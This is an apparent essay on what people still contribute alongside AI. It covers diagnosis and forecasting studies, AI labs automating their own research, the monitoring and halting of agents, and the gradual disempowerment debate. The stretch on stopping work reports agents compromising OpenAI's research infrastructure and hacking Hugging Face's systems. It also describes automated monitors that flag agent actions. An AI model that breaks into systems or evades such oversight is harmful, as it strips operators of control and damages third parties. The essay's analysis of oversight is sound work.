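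A person who trusts their own answer too much loses the benefit of the machine's advice, and one who always defers to the machine adds nothing. Someone who defers at the wrong times can do worse than either. For example, a doctor might overrule the machine on common illnesses, where it is reliable, and accept its advice on a rare one that the doctor knows well.

### Doctors with and without a model

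Diagnosis suits such experiments because researchers can use written cases with known answers. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) gave 20 clinicians difficult cases from a set of 302 published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and asked them to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Specialists who had the full case report then judged the lists without knowing what help each clinician had received.

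Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 36% of cases when they worked unaided, 44% when they could search the internet and other references, and 52% when they could also consult a language model built for diagnosis. The model helped the clinicians considerably, but it did better alone, listing the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a smaller gain in a randomised trial with 50 American physicians. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the final answer. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

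Part of that gap may come from differences in skill at instructing the AI. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians used it however they liked and had no training in it. The amateurs who won in 2005 had a similar advantage over the grandmasters. If skill explains part of the gap, training could raise the physicians' score. But software can also supply good instructions automatically, so this skill may not keep physicians necessary for long.

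Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem of deference. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, they took more than 2,100 written cases, with about 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had already given on an online platform, and added the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software then combined the physicians' and models' ranked lists into one. No physician saw a model's answer, so none had to decide whether to trust it.

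Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups made up of only one or the other. The models as a group outperformed about 85% of the physicians, but the physicians still helped because they made different mistakes. When the models missed a diagnosis, physicians often identified it.

This is the best evidence in medicine that weaker partners can improve a stronger machine, and the large sample makes it hard to dismiss. It is less informative about current models, because all five models tested date from 2023 or early 2024 and newer ones make fewer errors on written cases. Whether physicians would still add something depends on whether they can solve a good share of the cases that newer models get wrong. The physicians' role is also modest. Each one contributes an answer to a pool but has no say in how the software weighs it or what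 happens to the patient.

### Forecasts and product ideas

A weaker partner can contribute more easily when the answer is a number, because two estimates can be averaged. A hospital might ask a manager and a machine how many patients will arrive next week and take the average. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the average has a mean squared error of (a + b)/4, where a is the machine's mean squared error and b is the manager's. The average is therefore more accurate than the machine's estimate alone whenever the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the machine's.

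A weighted average does better still. If the hospital weights each estimate in proportion to one over its squared error, the combined error is ab/(a + b), which is always below a. The weaker partner therefore always helps, but sometimes very little. The manager reduces the error by 25% when b is 3a, but by only 1% when b is 99a, and that 1% may be worth less than an hour of the manager's time.

Experiments on forecasting support the case for averaging. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions about future events to 12 language models and compared the models' median forecast with that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. They found no clear difference in accuracy. In a second study, they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let each model revise its forecast. The models became between 17% and 28% more accurate,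 but averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate still.

So models, like physicians, can fail to make the best use of a partner's answer. Both models are long out of date and there were only 31 questions, so the numbers have little bearing on current systems. The finding about averaging is more likely to hold, because it follows from the arithmetic as long as the two sides make different errors and neither is much more accurate than the other.

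In a company, AI may take the place of a colleague as a work partner. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They developed product ideas either alone or in pairs that combined commercial and technical staff, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Pairs without AI produced ideas that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of individuals without AI. Relative to the same baseline, ideas were 0.37 standard deviations better from individuals with AI and 0.39 better from pairs with AI.

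Adding a second person therefore raised average quality by 0.24 without AI but by only about 0.02 with it. Pairs with AI were still more likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, which may matter more than the average to a company that needs one outstanding product. The experiment did not test AI alone, so it can't show what the remaining person contributed.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these studies answer questions that somebody else has chosen, and in diagnosis, preparing those questions takes a good deal of human work. A written case lists the relevant symptoms and test results because a doctor thought to look for them. A real patient may mention the important symptom last, or not at all, and the doctor has to decide which tests are worth the expense and discomfort. The score for a model "alone" therefore includes help from whoever examined the patient. A system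 that interviewed patients and ordered tests itself would need a separate trial, and people might add more or less to its performance than they did in these studies.

Nobody in these studies has to answer for the outcome, and a wrong diagnosis also harms no one. A doctor who makes one in a hospital may face the patient's family, a court or the loss of a licence. That could change how people use a machine's advice, in ways that are hard to predict. Some doctors might check more carefully, and others might follow the machine because a decision the software recommended is easier to defend. Patients may also want someone who can be held responsible, even if that person doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

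Most of the tasks also take only minutes or hours, while in a long project small differences in error rates add up. If a machine has to complete 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of finishing without an error. A person who catches half the errors and causes none raises that to 78%. If the same person also spoils one correct step in every hundred, the chance falls to 47%. Single questions can provide rough estimates of these rates, but they are much less useful for judging whether a person would notice, halfway through months of software or research work, that the project had the wrong goal.

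## What people still do in AI laboratories

AI companies now give agents much of their own programming and research, including tasks far longer than those on which researchers have tested teams of people and AI. These companies build the agents and compete on speed, so if people keep a role there, it is unlikely that the companies have overlooked the chance to automate it.

### How much of the work agents do

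In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an index measuring Claude's share of the company's AI research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved.

| Level | Division of work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
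|---|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then tests and deploys a solution | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February. The word "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role in these tasks, since Claude leads the work on someone else's behalf, and a person still writes the prompt and supervises.

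According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was rating its own work. Small rating errors could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure. The index also does not show how much each task matters. A laboratory could automate nine tasks in ten and still depend on people for the one that determines whether a new model is any good.

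About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most.

OpenAI had made a comparable claim eleven days earlier. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a task a person would finish in one still adds a full day to the count.

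People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is only a loose measure of dependence, because a one-line correction would count the same as a complete change of plan.

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but these are still large sums for one employee to use. The company could run the same agents without the researchers. It presumably keeps both because the agents achieve more when somebody directs them, which makes researchers and agents complements for now.

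Some employees have already lost part of their role to AI agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions and began improving other systems.

### How much faster the research goes

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on data about models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

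The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

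On a simple reading, 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, so without that help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. To find out whether the researchers are essential, METR would have needed an estimate of how fast the models would improve if the researchers stopped working, and nobody has published one.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR got this figure from informal polls and interviews, and people may well overestimate their own gains. But some of the gap between 12 and 1.9 could be real. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left 48% unchanged, the whole would take 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 0.52, of the original time, which is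 a speed-up of about 1.9. Even if the faster part took no time, the speed-up would be only about 2.1.

Waiting for experiments to run slows work in AI laboratories, and people may slow it too. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance among 802 developers, with pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times the baseline. If total review time stays the same, each proposal gets less than half as much as before.

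Reviewers are essential for now because human review limits the pace of work, but that is also the company's best reason to replace them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, and human review was the constraint earlier in 2026, laboratories must be finding ways to review faster, review less or leave the reviewing to machines. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

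METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

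### Two papers without researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing what happens when agents work without human researchers. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no agent could look up the answers, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, full access to the web, graphics chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

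The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Apart from setting things up, people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers had polled their collaborators in advance, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

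Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and did not rethink the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

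Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the failures were not unique to Claude. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much AI development depends on open questions like these. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that much of it consists of raising a score that a computer can check. Agents are already good at that, and at repeating other people's research. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A laboratory that could advance by trying thousands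 of variations and keeping the best would have much less need for the judgment these agents lacked.

### Skill and authority

The people still working in AI laboratories set goals, judge results, grant resources, answer for harm and halt work. They are needed partly because the work requires their skill and partly because the rules require their authority. For example, a junior engineer may know better than the chief executive whether a model is ready for release but lack the authority to release it.

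OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. People seem to have only a small advantage in choosing smaller goals, such as which experiment to run next. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced much the same hypotheses as the authors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested the better next step in 64% of 129 cases in which researchers had taken a detour. The comparison favors Claude because the researchers had already gone off course, but it does suggest that AI can sometimes correct an expert's choice of direction.

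Deciding what Anthropic should build is mainly a matter of authority. An agent with excellent research taste has no more right to change the company's priorities than a brilliant consultant has. That authority can weaken in practice, though. A research director who picks one of five proposals written and compared by agents makes the final decision but has little influence over the options. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself* quotes the company's warning that models that speed up their own development could become harder to understand or control.

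Judging results takes much more skill, and the two rejected papers are good evidence that people still have some skill that agents lack. The size of this advantage is unclear. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the reviewer built into the agents' system never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But that reviewer listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Since both papers were bad, the test can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

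It also matters who has the authority to judge. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

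METR can publish its opinion, but Anthropic applies its own policy and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. Better access should improve their judgment, but it doesn't by itself let them halt anything.

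The company owns the chips and the money, so deciding how to allocate them depends largely on authority. This may be the strongest control people have over AI agents, which can do nothing without computing power. Research skill also doesn't settle some of these decisions, because they have no technically correct answer. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk people will accept in return for faster progress.

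People could still lose this control without giving up ownership. If a laboratory let software assign chips each week to the projects whose scores had improved most, the agents best at raising scores would in effect be spending the managers' budget.

People still answer for harm, which takes hardly any skill. After serious damage, somebody may have to pay compensation or lose a job, and an AI agent has no money or career to lose. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes agents that organised themselves without people, forming roles and conventions that shaped what later agents did. Grinbaum argues that acting independently doesn't make such a group responsible for its actions. Responsibility, on this view, is part of the practices of judging and settling conflicts, and these can't hold a group to account when its membership shifts and it has no fixed way of making decisions. The company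 and its staff therefore have to answer for what the agents do, even when no employee took part.

Requiring human approval keeps people in place but may leave them open to blame, because the company needs somebody in a role that has almost no control. For example, an engineer might have to approve 400 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day. With 72 seconds for each, the engineer can't understand most of them, yet will take the blame if one causes an accident.

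### Stopping the work

In July 2026, OpenAI had to use its power to stop work. On 20 July, it shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed on hold.

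Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused a service after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Shutting down a service takes little skill. OpenAI could do it because it had the right to and because its agents still depended on machines it controlled. Noticing the problem was harder, and OpenAI did so too late to prevent the harm.

Software now does most of the routine work of stopping AI agents. At Anthropic, monitoring software checks every agent's action before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time employees. The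 efficiency objection has largely succeeded here. People handle a few exceptional cases and can still shut everything down, but they depend on software to alert them when a shutdown is needed.

A pause can also slow a laboratory less than it seems to. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted a model called Astra after preliminary evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class work in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about 25 of every 100 units of computing power, and that researchers moved about 13 of the 15 units freed to other models.

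OpenAI's restriction contained one model, as intended. Slowing AI research as a whole would require limiting total computing power, probably at more than one company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for both a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Without such rules, a laboratory that stops alone, like the well-governed communities that Tang and plex discussed, can lose to rivals that carry on.

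As agents take on more of the work, a laboratory also loses more by stopping them. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, so switching them all off would have removed less than half of the organisation's working time. By mid-August, it would have removed about three-quarters. The company still has the right to switch them off, but it would now lose much more research for each day they were off.

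## Economies and states that need fewer people

Even when AI agents supply most of a laboratory's working time, its managers own the chips and can switch the agents off. Nobody has that kind of control over a whole economy or state. People influence these in many small ways, by working, buying, voting and sometimes refusing to cooperate. Some researchers think much of this influence depends on people being needed, and that they will lose it as AI takes over their work.

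### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting out a government or refusing to buy a product, and partly because the systems have never been able to work without people. A mining company run only for profit still has to pay enough to attract miners, and a king who cares only about conquest still has to feed his soldiers.

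| System | What it has needed from people | What people have gained | What AI could supply instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and decisions | Wages, and goods made for people who earn them | Workers and managers |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Schools, public health and a say in government | Revenue, weapons and administration |
| Culture | Minds to create ideas and pass them on | Ideas that mostly let the people who hold them survive | Writers, artists and companions |

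AI would weaken people's influence both as workers and as consumers. A company that replaces its accountants with software no longer has to offer anything accountants want. The former accountants have less to spend, so other companies cater less to their tastes. Nobody has to intend this, since each manager may only be trying to keep up with competitors.

When people lose influence in one system, they also lose it faster in the others. Suppose a region's largest employer automates its factories. Its former workers pay less tax, so the regional government comes to rely on the employer for revenue. The employer uses AI to write persuasive articles in favour of automation, and politicians relax the rules that had slowed it. More firms then automate. Kulveit and colleagues think that such a process could leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and that by then people might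 be unable to reverse it.

People could lose some control well before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If newspaper reporters who publish whatever their assistants draft outsell reporters who write their own stories, the news may reflect human judgment less and less while people still hold every newsroom job.

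In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit claims that civilisation serves people as well as it does mostly because they are useful. David Duvenaud, another researcher behind the argument, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He attributes democracy to competition between nations, because a country gained military strength and output by schooling its people and letting them share in power.

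Slavery is a serious counterexample to the claim that being needed helps people, since planters needed the people they enslaved. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that being needed helps people who are free to withhold their work. That claim is still enough for the argument, because a strike does little harm to a company that can run without the strikers.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related difficulty that the argument assumes present systems serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they already serve people badly, the problem is older than AI, and a remedy that only preserved them would achieve little.

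### The working horse

The horse is the best-known example of a worker replaced by machines, but the first machines to compete with horses increased the demand for them.

A railway carries grain between stations, but somebody still has to haul it from the farm to the first station and from the last station to the mill. *The Horse And His Master Part 2*, an old book on horses, describes how railways opened the American prairies to farming and helped cities grow, which created demand for more and heavier horses. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the number of horses, ponies and mules in the United States rose from 8.27 million in 1870 to 21.5 million in 1900.

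The average price of a farm horse also rose between 1900 and 1907, by about 112% to $94.50, according to *Horses Still In Demand*, a newspaper item from about 1908. The item concluded that the country was further than ever from a "horseless age" and that cars had arrived just in time to prevent a shortage of horses.

The number of horses and mules peaked at more than 25 million in 1920, fell by 44% over the next two decades, and was below 3.4 million by 1958. Trains had replaced horses only on long journeys, but cars, trucks and tractors could also replace them on short journeys and for ploughing.

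Horses could still pull a plough, but they had always been expensive to keep. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that between 1880 and 1920 farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of all harvested cropland, and that those in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. Once tractors could replace them, their work was no longer worth their feed, and a farmer who bought a tractor could sell the crops that the horses would have eaten.

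Much of the decline in horse numbers happened because owners stopped breeding replacements. According to *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper report from the mid-1920s, only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. Of the horses on farms, 43% were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four.

Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children. They also receive their own wages, whereas the higher horse prices of 1907 went to the owners. People can save, buy shares in the tractor company, and vote to tax it. They are also customers, so a company that dismisses workers may lose sales, while tractor makers lost nothing when horses disappeared.

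These are good reasons to doubt that people will end up like horses, but most depend on conditions other than the value of human work. Saving requires an income, votes matter only if governments respect them, and customers without money have no influence on sellers. The comparison with horses therefore leaves open how well people would be protected once their work was worth less than their living costs.

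Someone judging horses' prospects by their numbers and price in 1907 would have been very optimistic, though the peak was only 13 years away. Rising demand for human work alongside today's AI would be equally weak evidence about demand for it alongside later systems that can do the whole job.

### A role without a living wage

Economists often answer such worries with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain by dividing work even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can pack 10 boxes or translate 100 pages in an hour, while a person can pack 2 boxes or translate 2 pages. If the person spends an hour packing, that frees 12 minutes of the machine's time, enough to translate 20 pages, whereas the person could have translated only 2 in that hour. It therefore makes sense for the person to pack, because the machine's advantage is smaller in packing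 than in translating.

The person therefore has a role, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the role pays enough to live on. If machine time costs $1 an hour and owners can add as many machines as they like, a machine packs a box for 10 cents. Nobody will then pay a person who packs two boxes an hour more than 20 cents an hour.

If machines are so scarce that an hour of their time costs $50, packing a box by machine costs $5, and the person can earn up to $10 an hour. In general, the most that an employer will pay is

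(h/m) × c,

where h is what a person produces in an hour, m is what a machine produces and c is the cost of an hour of machine time. If the person needs $40 a day to live and works eight hours, machine time has to cost at least $25 an hour.

The person's pay can fall even while machines stay scarce. If an improved machine packs 100 boxes an hour and still costs $50 an hour, the most the person can earn falls from $10 to $1. Scarcity can also raise the cost of living. If machine time is expensive because there isn't enough electricity, people will have to pay more for heating, and $10 may not buy much.

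Even the role is less certain than the principle implies, because the example ignores the costs of employing a worker beyond wages. If supervision and floor space cost the employer 25 cents an hour, someone whose packing is worth 20 cents an hour will not be hired. Horses could have kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling, but that didn't keep them in work once a stable and feed cost more than the hauling was worth.

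### When growth no longer depends on labour

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, wages similarly converge to what the computing power needed to do a person's job would be worth in its best alternative use. Total output becomes linear in computing power and labour, so an additional unit of either always adds the same amount, however much of it there already is.

Suppose there are 100 million workers, and that doing one worker's job takes one unit of computing power. Each worker produces $50,000 a year, and so does each unit of computing power.

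| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 million | 100 million |
| Units of computing power | 100 million | 9.9 billion |
| Output a year | $10 trillion | $500 trillion |
| Wage a year | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Labour's share of output | 50% | 1% |
| Output lost if everyone stopped working | 50% | 1% |

The workers in this example never become poorer, but the economy almost stops depending on them. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this as AGI separating economic growth from human labour.

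Many workers would keep their jobs only because computing power had more important uses, such as reducing existential risks, an example Fortune (2026) quotes from Restrepo.

Wages hold up in the example because additional computing power never loses its value. The opposite happens in the example of boxes packed for 20 cents an hour, where owners keep adding machines until machine time is nearly worthless. Better software could also lower wages. If a new program did one worker's job with a tenth of the computing power, and nothing else improved, that worker's wage would fall to $5,000. If the same improvement applied to every job, wages would stay at $50,000, because each unit of computing power would produce ten times as much.

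The opposing argument is that some essential task may remain beyond machines. Labour's share of income would then rise as machines improve, because most of the income would go to the people who do that task. Suppose a house needs $20,000 of design and materials and $20,000 of carpentry, and only people can do the carpentry. If AI and automated factories cut the cost of design and materials to $200, carpenters will receive 99% of what a house costs instead of half.

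The argument fails as soon as a machine can do the task at an affordable price. If a robot can do the carpentry for $5,000, no carpenter can charge more for equal work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that machines will remain unable to do some essential physical task, which would avoid this problem. That assumption might hold for some time, but it is hard to see why it would hold forever and at every price.

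Customers may also prefer a human to a machine that does the work equally well. Chess players still attract an audience even though any good engine could beat them. Hanson allowed for such jobs in his growth model. If customers in the later economy spent 10% of their income on services from people, the 100 million workers would share $50 trillion, or $500,000 each. If they spent only 1%, each worker would get $50,000.

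Work that customers want done by people seems more secure than carpentry, because a better machine can't remove that preference. But preferences can change, especially among customers who grew up with machines. Someone who wants a human therapist today might think differently after ten years with a good artificial one. Such work would also suit some people far better than others, since an audience that insists on human singers may still want to hear only the best few hundred.

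In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that overall employment in the United States was still growing, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of other workers. Part of this decline could have other causes. If AI is the main cause, it has first reduced employment in the junior jobs where people learn to do senior ones.

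### Living as owners

People might not need wages if they own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the most detailed critiques of Kulveit and colleagues, makes this its main economic objection. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may keep those wages low, and governments could tax them.

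The critique accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on. It therefore expects AI to concentrate power among a few people, and sees no good reason why those few would lose it too. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. It guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (AI is *aligned* if it does what the people it serves want.)

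This objection counts strongly against the claim that all human beings would lose power. But it is much less comforting to people who own no shares, because their position would depend on the generosity of the few owners.

Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have no other way to support themselves. If everyone lived on dividends, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and would need the state to protect their property just when the state needed them less.

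Owners' share of wealth can also shrink without any theft. The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Aristocrats owned much of the wealth when industrialisation began, but others built the new industries and overtook them. Ordinary investors may likewise be unable to buy into the fastest-growing companies while those companies are private. The critics answer that such restrictions would apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. The restrictions would therefore make some people richer than others without giving AI an advantage over humanity. That seems right as long as the law treats AI systems no better than human investors.

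A further reply is that people could own things in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. One reader objected that English kings lost their power by force rather than gradually, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and later drove out James II. The objection is fair, but later monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, so gradual loss may be easier once it is clear who would win a fight.

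In a comment on Kulveit's post announcing the paper (2025), Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment would be so bad. Groups often lose relative power as an economy grows, and hardly anyone regrets that the industrial revolution reduced the influence of aristocrats. The comparison works best if people keep a comfortable life and the protection of the law, as the aristocrats did. It also assumes that those who gain influence matter morally, as the rest of the population did, and it is uncertain whether AIs do.

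The economic models cannot settle this dispute, because they usually assume that property is secure. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticizes economists for letting the numbers change while assuming that society keeps roughly its present structure. Kulveit also compares some answers to a shell game, because they keep moving the difficulty out of sight. For example, an economist may say that the state will redistribute income but leave others to explain why a state that no longer needs most people would do so.

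### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend on their people less than others. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a precedent for governments that would get most of their income from AI.

The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say in government, and can buy support or pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries can mislead, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up both undemocratic and dependent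 on oil. When they followed individual countries over long periods, they found no general tendency for oil to make those countries less democratic.

Ross and a colleague answered that the harmful effect appeared mainly after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil industries that foreign companies had run. If so, the effect depends on who receives the money, and the precedent would be more relevant to a government that owned or heavily taxed its AI industry than to one whose AI companies kept their profits.

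*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need their labour. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on health care, subsidies and public jobs for citizens. Saudi citizens have very little control over their government but mostly live far better than people in many democracies. Their case supports the control objection but counts against the idea that a state always neglects people whose work it doesn't need.

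Qatar fits even less well with the idea that being needed protects people. Foreign workers make up the great majority of its population and do most of the work. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive generous benefits, while a foreign builder may live in a crowded dormitory and has to leave when the job ends. Qatar would stop functioning without its foreign workers, but it can replace any one of them from abroad. It treats citizens well because the state is run for their benefit, so they are needed by purpose. The rulers could in principle narrow the group that the state serves.

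Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It already had universal suffrage, independent courts and competent officials when companies discovered large oil fields there in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money before anyone could use it to escape their control. The government invests its oil income abroad through a public fund and aims to spend only the expected return each year.

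Norway's example is encouraging but incomplete, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and taxes on the non-oil economy pay for most public services. An AI economy like the one in the table, with 1% of output from labour, would put far more strain on democratic institutions than oil has. Even the most autocratic oil state needs soldiers willing to obey it, and they sometimes refuse, a risk that a government with automated police and weapons would not face.

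*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, responds to worries about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute its returns to those who lose their jobs. Norway's example supports this response for countries that already have strong institutions. The oil autocracies suggest that redistribution can also happen without votes, but then people depend on their rulers' goodwill. *Position* urges governments to pass a tax on AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Norway had strong institutions before it had oil wealth, which is a good argument for that timing.

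However, a tax leaves the revenue in the government's hands, which is what led to the trouble in the oil states. The essay collection *Intelligence Curse* proposes spreading control as well as income, by aligning AI systems directly with individual users and giving everyone a part in running the AI economy. That would protect people better than a payment the government could stop, provided they could keep their AI systems if the government turned against them.

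### Advice and resistance

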